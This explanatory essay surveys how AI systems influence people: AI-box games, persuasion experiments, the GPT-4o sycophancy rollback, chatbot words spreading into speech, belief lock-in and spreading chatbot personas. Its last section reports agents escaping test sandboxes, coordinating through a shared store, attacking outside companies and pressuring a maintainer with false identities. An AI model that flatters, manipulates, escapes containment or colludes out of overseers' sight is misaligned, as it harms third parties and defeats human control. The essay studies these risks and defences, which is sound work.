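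In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes playing three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper who lost the first of these games later recalled being indifferent to the money and curious about the methods, and still supported boxing.

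The rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky's reason was that anyone who read a transcript would say they would have answered differently. He has disclosed only that he used no special trick. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave way to a good argument, to tiredness or to a wish to publicise the dangers of AI. When people suspected cheating, Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has to announce the release, and that getting someone to agree to this "shows something in itself".

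### Later players

Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. According to LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this discussion, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all of them. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins by Tuxedage, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and proposes changes to Yudkowsky's rules. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* let the AI out with no money at stake.

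*Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* describes a game that the AI player lost. The player had written a warning that a program would send the gatekeeper the most disgusting text on the internet, line by line, until the gatekeeper released the AI. This threat exploited the game's rules, which would have required the gatekeeper to read the text, whereas a real guard could walk away.

The most informative game is one whose logs pinkgothic (2015) published in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* with the gatekeeper's consent, although the players had to reconstruct part of the conversation from memory. Before the game, the gatekeeper put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0 per cent. He thought a real oracle would have a 25 per cent chance of persuading him and an 80 per cent chance of persuading an average person.

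pinkgothic, who expected to lose and claimed no skill in argument, played a friendly AI that desperately wanted to leave its confinement. The gatekeeper set the pace with his own questions for about two of the two and a half hours. pinkgothic thinks this helped the AI side, because a gatekeeper so absorbed in his part found it hard to step outside it. If so, the result owes something to role-playing, which a real guard would not be doing. One reader commented that they would never have done what this gatekeeper did, much as Yudkowsky had predicted, but was convinced that somebody would.

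### What the games can establish

Yudkowsky's opponents couldn't think of an argument that would persuade them, so they inferred that none could. A single honest loss by a confident gatekeeper shows that this inference is unreliable. The games support little else, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

These games provide almost no evidence about how often guards would give way. The players chose to take part, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, his three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. His two losses offer little reassurance, because a human player is a poor stand-in for a system far more intelligent than any human.

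The incentives are also unrealistic, both for refusing to release the AI and for releasing it. A real guard might fear a catastrophe, which is a stronger reason to refuse than $10, but a real AI could also offer a cure that works.

A sensible operator also wouldn't give one person sole authority to release the AI. A contributor to the forum discussion *The AI Box Experiment* compares the gatekeeper to a prison. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because the decision belongs to a system with rules, checks and penalties for disloyal staff. If three guards each gave way 60 per cent of the time and all had to agree, the AI would get out in about 22 per cent of cases, assuming their decisions were independent. The decisions probably wouldn't be independent, because an argument that persuades one guard is likely to help persuade the others.

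### Conversations with 77,000 people

Controlled studies avoid many of these problems by assigning people at random and measuring everyone the same way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The positions covered 707 issues. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

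In the average condition, the average agreement rating rose by 9.4 points, for example from 45 to about 54. This does not mean that 9 per cent of people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift agreement by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In one experiment, they contacted participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

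Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. A context reset cannot prevent that part of the effect, because the model needs no memory to write one message.

The researchers assigned the models one of eight strategies. The most successful was to supply facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Williams and colleagues' models gained much more from telling users apart, but the simulated users in that study probably differed far more in what they rewarded than survey participants do.

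More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. However, telling another model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive. Filtering out false claims would therefore probably leave much of the influence in place.

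Selection alone could also increase influence. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The small model's weights stayed the same, and every reply was one it might have given anyway. The translator also steers by choosing among acceptable sentences, although Hackenburg and colleagues built their selector to persuade.

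### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The first three used the same kind of opinion scale, on ten British policy issues. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best could win £1,000, and many also earned a bonus for each conversation. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The "selected" members of the public were the top tenth of 1,154 people in an earlier persuasion tournament.

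| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This did not make them significantly more persuasive. Among the 275 people in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

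In the remaining experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.4 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 17.2 pence, nearly three times as much. In a revised version of the paper, the ratio is more than three. This is stronger evidence than a rating because people gave up real money, though the sums were tiny.

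In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, about four and a half to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on donations.

### From audiences to guards

In both sets of experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people, so the results measure the models' ability to persuade but can't show whether a system would influence people without being told to. Better evidence on that question comes from Williams and colleagues' training experiments and from observations of systems in use, such as an agent that pressured a software maintainer.

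Nobody had asked the participants to guard anything, either. They lost nothing by agreeing more strongly with a policy, and they did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A gatekeeper would know they were talking to a machine and would have a reason to be suspicious. Knowing may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Practice might help, since Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, describes a study in which participants paired with an AI persuader grew harder to persuade as the experiment went on.

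An average shift has different consequences for a guard and for an audience. Suppose a guard's willingness to release an AI is 5 out of 100. A shift of 10 points raises it to 15, and the guard still refuses. The same shift could change many decisions if an oracle has a million readers and many of them are close to undecided about some purchase or vote. The studies are therefore better evidence that permitted answers can influence people than that an AI could persuade a guard to open the sandbox.

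Whether the effect fades matters less for a guard, who needs to give way only once. For readers who consult a system every day, it matters more whether repeated conversations renew the effect or make them resistant. Neither set of experiments measured this over months of ordinary use.

### Yes, no or maybe

A common reply to the AI-box games is to propose limiting what the AI can say. *AI box question* assumes that a superintelligence could talk a person into anything, but asks why its operators could not restrict it to a short list of answers such as "Yes", "No", "Maybe" and "The first option". The low-bandwidth oracle is a formal version of this idea.

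The persuasion studies give this some support. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI that wrote about 51 words per reply at roughly the debaters' speed. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because length and speed changed together, the test can't separate their effects, but the drop in claims fits the earlier finding about information.

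Cutting the replies by more than four-fifths reduced an effect of nearly 14 points by only 4.2, or about 30 per cent, and the AI was still as persuasive as coached debate champions. A modest word limit would therefore be weak protection. One-word answers would remove the facts altogether, and probably most of this kind of persuasion, though neither study tested answers that short.

People who replied to the poster had more practical objections. One doubted that such limited access would be enough to accomplish anything important. Developers also need to see much more than a few short outputs to build and debug a system, and someone could steal the system and run it without the restriction. These objections concern whether anyone would keep to the list, and the first is a familiar drawback of a narrow channel.

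A short answer can also influence people without the kind of persuasion these experiments measured. Participants talked to strangers, who had to rely on arguments. Someone who consults an oracle because its last hundred answers were right may cancel an operation on the word "no", without hearing an argument. That influence comes from the oracle's record, so limiting the oracle to fewer possible answers does not reduce it.

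## Observations of deployed chatbots and of agents under test

In the persuasion experiments, researchers recruited people to talk briefly to an AI. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots by choice, so researchers can look for the translator's kind of influence in ordinary life. To confirm the whole mechanism, they would need separate evidence that a chatbot's answers change what people say, believe or do, and that this change raised a score developers used to train or choose the chatbot. If only the first is true, the influence is real but nothing has selected for it.

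### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched how people used it over the weekend and changed its standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

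Users' ratings affected this update at two points, the first of which was training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

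The second was the decision to release. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the new version anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

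This is a real example of an outer loop. Like the translator's developers, OpenAI compared two versions in live use and kept the one with better results, although that version was worse in ways the results did not show.

However, the episode doesn't show that the model gained by changing its users. People can enjoy a flattering reply immediately, and a thumbs-up then rewards the flattery directly. To show steering, OpenAI would need evidence that the new version changed what people later wanted or wrote, and that this change improved the model's ratings. Its account includes no such measurement. OpenAI also can't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the same update changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data, and it presents its explanation as an early assessment. In some cases a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, so a context reset that also cleared those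 memories might have helped a little.

One of OpenAI's remedies could make steering more rewarding. In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But a long-term score also rewards a model for changing what people want, which the simulated recommenders did when researchers trained them for long-run engagement.

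OpenAI's other main remedy doesn't have this problem. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model whose behaviour worried testers, even if users in the live comparison preferred it.

### What users come back for

Changing a chatbot's manner can change the requests it later receives. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment that tested a "relational" persona, with 9,586 observations of whether users came back and what for. The persona raised the chance of a later social conversation by 1.2 percentage points and of a later session with no substantive purpose by 1.4 points. Weaker evidence suggests that it also brought people back for practical tasks. It had no clear effect on how often they came back to learn something.

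This experiment resembles the comparison of the translator's two versions, one of which brought in more requests about the weather. The effects are small, but a company that counted return visits would rate the relational persona more highly, and OpenAI's live comparisons include patterns of use. The experiment did not test the full loop, because it measured how a persona affects users but did not train or select a model on the result.

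### Chatbot words in human speech

The spread of words that ChatGPT often used is the closest real parallel to the translator. Early GPT models often wrote "delve" where most people would have written "explore" or "examine". They also overused "meticulous", "intricacies" and "showcase". These words soon became more common in scientific papers, but that alone doesn't show that people had adopted them, because authors may have pasted in chatbot text.

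The same doubt applies to other writing. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) estimates that by 2026 more than 15 per cent of motions in the UK parliament, and more than 9 per cent in Sweden's, had at least one AI-written paragraph. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news articles from 2020–2021 with those from 2023–2024. Words that chatbots favour became more common in 26 of the 34 languages and rose by 15.1 per cent on average, while matched ordinary words fell by 4.5 per cent. The rise may come partly from journalists picking up the words and partly from their using chatbots to write.

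Unscripted speech is better evidence, since nobody can paste a word into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study they have since enlarged, searched for the words in podcasts. Their method has three parts:

1. They had GPT models edit texts written by people, and gave each word a score for how much more often it appeared after editing.
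2. They collected English-language podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept those with real exchanges between speakers that an audio classifier, trained on human judgements, rated as spontaneous. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.
3. For each word, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid. They chose the weights so that the mix followed the word's use closely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

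The table gives the percentage difference between the share of episodes containing "delve" and the share the synthetic control predicted. If the control predicted the word in 100 of 10,000 episodes, +44 per cent means the word appeared in about 144.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
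| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, use of the word fell slightly over the earlier period. The estimate for science and technology has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 22 to 63 per cent. The estimate for education is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

Yakura and colleagues found that 28 of the 36 words GPT models favoured most became more common in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release, and 13 of these increases were statistically significant. Half of the favoured words peaked at 50 per cent or more above their controls. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT existed.

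Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar shift in a much smaller collection. They compared 22.1 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, using the same number of episodes of each podcast in both periods. Of the 20 target words that appeared, 14 became more common and six less common. The average rise was about 23 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for synonyms. The results for single words are shaky. "Delve" rose by 47 per cent, but speakers used it only a few dozen times in each period, and "crucial" and "realm", which chatbots also favour, fell significantly. Anderson and colleagues do not settle whether AI caused the shift or the words were spreading anyway.

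To test whether a chatbot alone could cause such a change, Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58 per cent of cases and the alternative in 23 per cent. Only 15 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

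The chatbot was no longer in the conversation by the time of that test, so clearing its context would have changed nothing. Clearing context would not have affected the podcasts either, because a model's preference for "delve" is in its weights. However, the experiment covers only a few minutes and doesn't show that a word learned this way lasts for months.

The podcast speakers' use of "delve" peaked in mid-2024 and then fell below the level that the control predicted. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in scientific writing, where the affected vocabulary is only slightly more than a thousand words. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once they associated it with AI, and that OpenAI reacted by changing its models. Other words that chatbots favour, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.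 People can evidently resist this kind of influence when they notice it, but the translator's idioms about the wind would be much harder to notice than a word as conspicuous as "delve".

Nobody has shown that the spread of these words raised ChatGPT's score, but there is some evidence for a link in the other direction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, cites research that traces the overused words to training on human ratings, which suggests that raters rewarded the words before the public picked them up. A feedback loop would also require people who had picked up "delve" to give higher ratings to answers that contained it. Later GPT models used the word less, which is some evidence against such a loop, although OpenAI may have removed it on purpose.

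A model's score could also rise more slowly, as people adopt its phrases. Developers often judge a model by how closely its output matches human writing, so if new human writing comes to resemble the model's output, the score will rise without the model improving. Even the translator's fixed test set could favour version B if the developers commissioned the reference translations from people who had spent years listening to that version. No study of spoken words has tested for this.

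### Beliefs that return to the model

A chatbot's influence on people's opinions matters more than its influence on their words. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a language model learns from its users' beliefs while the users learn from the model. They fear this could lead to "lock-in", in which a false belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

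In the mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, and each person then combines this report with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count those beliefs twice, and the AI then learns their updated beliefs and repeats them.

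Whether the error dies out depends on how much the two sides trust each other. If there are N − 1 people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂, the group fails to reach the truth when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Each time old evidence passes from the people to the AI and back, its influence is multiplied by this product. With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the influence of old evidence fades. With weights of 0.2, it is 4, so old evidence counts four times as heavily after each round trip. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and soon make no difference, and the group becomes very confident in an answer that chance determined early on.

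A real population could easily meet the condition if the weights did not change as the number of users grew, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to a source that speaks for a larger group. The model also leaves out conversations between people and independent fact-checking.

They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model that held opinions on four controversial subjects, such as whether population decline is good. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised what the group believed. In every case the group moved towards one extreme and stayed there. The researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority, so the result is little evidence of how much real people would trust it.

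Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were, particularly on morality, politics and religion. They could study three occasions when the site hosting the conversations changed to a newer version of a model. After each change, the variety of moral and political ideas in users' messages began to fall faster or rise more slowly.

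The other results are mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of these ideas fell among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after version changes, but only two of the drops were significant. The researchers describe the evidence as early-stage and don't know why the drops occurred.

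Even a clear drop would leave most of the loop untested. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and people may write different messages because it answers differently. That would be influence on users, but not evidence that the new version had learned its views from them. The messages also record what people asked about, which is only a rough guide to what they believed.

The study doesn't connect the loss of variety to any score. A narrower range of questions might be easier for a model to answer, just as weather was easier than law for the translator, but Qiu and colleagues did not measure how well the models answered. Their mathematical model doesn't include a score either. In it, an AI without aims could entrench a false belief even if training never rewarded it for doing so, and removing an incentive would therefore not prevent the problem.

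### Personas that users carry with them

After a context reset, a user can still paste the old text into a new conversation. Some people do this because they are attached to a chatbot character. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who save written character descriptions, exported chats, prompts and copies of stored memories, then use them to recreate their AI companions on another company's service. One user explained, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." The character can still come across differently on a different model. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, one user complains that GPT-5 "feels kinda heartless in comparison" with GPT-4o.

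For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and found many users whose chatbots had taken on similar characters with an interest in spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Many of these users posted long texts their chatbots had written. Some shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out such a character in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files that describe one character in enough detail to restore it. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, about half worked.

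In these cases, the user has the record and wants to restore it. The user serves the same function as the note in the meeting-room example, and can give the record to a different model whose weights were not involved in the first conversation.

Lopez has only weak evidence of how common this is or what causes it. She searched for striking cases, had no comparison group and often couldn't tell how much of a post the user had written. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase around the start of April, and she traces most of the cases to GPT-4o. She suspects that a late-March update caused the increase, because it began before both the sycophantic version and the feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats. The dates make that a reasonable guess, but other things also changed that spring.

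The characters' similarity doesn't prove that they spread from one conversation to another, either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that conversations alone drew all three models it tested away from their usual helpful character. The models drifted in conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, but much less when they helped with code or writing. Many users who raise the same subjects could therefore meet similar characters independently.

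*Persona Parasitology*, a response to Lopez, argues that if anything is spreading, it is a pattern of text and not the character. People copy some seeds more than others, so the patterns that survive will be those that get people to copy them. A character could sincerely express goodwill while the text that produces it harms its users as it spreads. This is another form of influence without a represented goal, and the selection happens on Reddit, outside any developer's control. The essay predicts that distinct variants will appear within about a year, each suited to a different way of spreading. Characters that still looked much alike in late 2026 would count against the theory.

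Training does not reward a chatbot for how often its text is copied, but a reader's comment on the essay suggests how the two might be connected. Training for engagement could easily teach a model to produce vaguely spiritual talk for people who enjoy it, because the reward is immediate. Teaching it to make people more receptive over several months would require developers to add up rewards across many conversations, and the commenter thinks this was beyond models like GPT-4o. Lopez reports that some users publish their chatbots' texts in the hope that future models will train on them. Even if that works, the next model would receive the texts as training data and would not be rewarded for their having spread.

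### Agents that went beyond their tests

Agents can affect more than just their users because they also run code and send messages. In 2026, several agents affected outside organisations during tests in ways their developers hadn't intended, though what failed differed from case to case.

In Anthropic's case, the sandbox was set up wrongly. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, relates that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in July and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access and that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that helped run the tests. It attacked one company because its name matched that of a fictional company in the exercise. In another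 case, Claude published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems before an automated check removed it.

A correctly configured sandbox would have prevented all of this. Claude was doing the task it had been given but was mistaken about where the exercise ended. The six runs don't give a useful estimate of how often this happens, because the rate depends on how many of the other runs also had internet access and a reason to use it.

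OpenAI's case involved both a faulty barrier and a shared channel. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems began looking for a way onto the internet in about April and had found one by late May. They also used a shared software store as a message board to divide up work. In July, during a security test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One OpenAI team had seen an agent post to the message board in May but did nothing. OpenAI acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the store.

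METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Each had its own context, but they shared the message board as an external memory, so clearing any one agent's context would have left the plans on the board.

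Unlike the weather translator, these agents appear to have been pursuing a goal. Green writes that they expected to find the answers to their test at Hugging Face, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. On either account, their actions were aimed at the test itself. That is better evidence of a represented goal than anything in the chatbot studies, but an attempt to get a better score doesn't prove that the score improved or that training had rewarded similar attempts.

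In test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, an agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, refused.

This incident resembles the AI-box games more than the others do, but it is more realistic than the games because the maintainer had a real project to protect and wasn't playing a part. An agent can also use false identities to look like a group of independent supporters, which weakens the defence of requiring several people to agree. A single refusal is very weak evidence of how other maintainers would respond, or how this one would respond to a better approach.

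### Would stricter isolation have been enough?

Several experts blamed the OpenAI incident on poor sandboxes. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out that OpenAI had not fully cut the test systems off from the network. She suggests in a CNN report, Gold, *What went wrong* (2026), that companies running dangerous tests should be able to turn off a model's network access by hand, and might have to send engineers to work inside the data centre instead of connecting remotely. The security specialist Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thought that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped, and that the incident was surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes.

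They are probably right about tests. An agent with no network connection could not have attacked Hugging Face, and agents with separate software stores could not have used a shared one to coordinate. Babcock and colleagues asked for that kind of separation in 2016. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent got around its network limits and contacted an outside chatbot. This was another failure to enforce isolation, so it isn't evidence that isolation can't work.

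Green is more concerned with agents that people use every day. He argues that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a place they could all reach, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal assistants share many such places, including email, workplace chat and shared documents. An instruction could therefore spread like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The instruction would have to take control of an agent that read it, and the agent would have to pass it on. OpenAI's researchers have found that models will pass on such instructions in tests, but Green knows of no case outside tests.

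The two sides largely describe different systems. A company can test an agent without giving it email, but an assistant that can't read other people's messages is little help with correspondence. An instruction could spread between agents through permitted messages even if every sandbox worked as intended. The agents wouldn't need a common aim, since each would only have to follow what it had read. Users who copy seed prompts from Reddit into their chatbots already do something similar by hand.

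Operators could defend against the kind of worm Green describes by limiting which messages an agent acts on, requiring a person to approve what it sends, or keeping agents that read strangers' messages away from important accounts. Each measure makes the agent slower or less useful, and companies are under pressure to give agents more freedom. Anthropic reports that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The company weighs the likelihood and size of possible damage against the benefits of using the agent, which grow as agents become able to do the work of a whole team. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told CNN that companies also have a strong incentive to avoid security controls that their competitors don't have.

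Newer tools mostly improve the barriers around code. In November 2026, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released sandboxes in which an agent's code runs inside the barrier while the agent stays outside. Operators can choose which internet addresses the code may contact and keep passwords out of its reach. These controls limit the damage bad code can do, but they don't check the messages the agent reads, so an instruction from another agent could still reach it.
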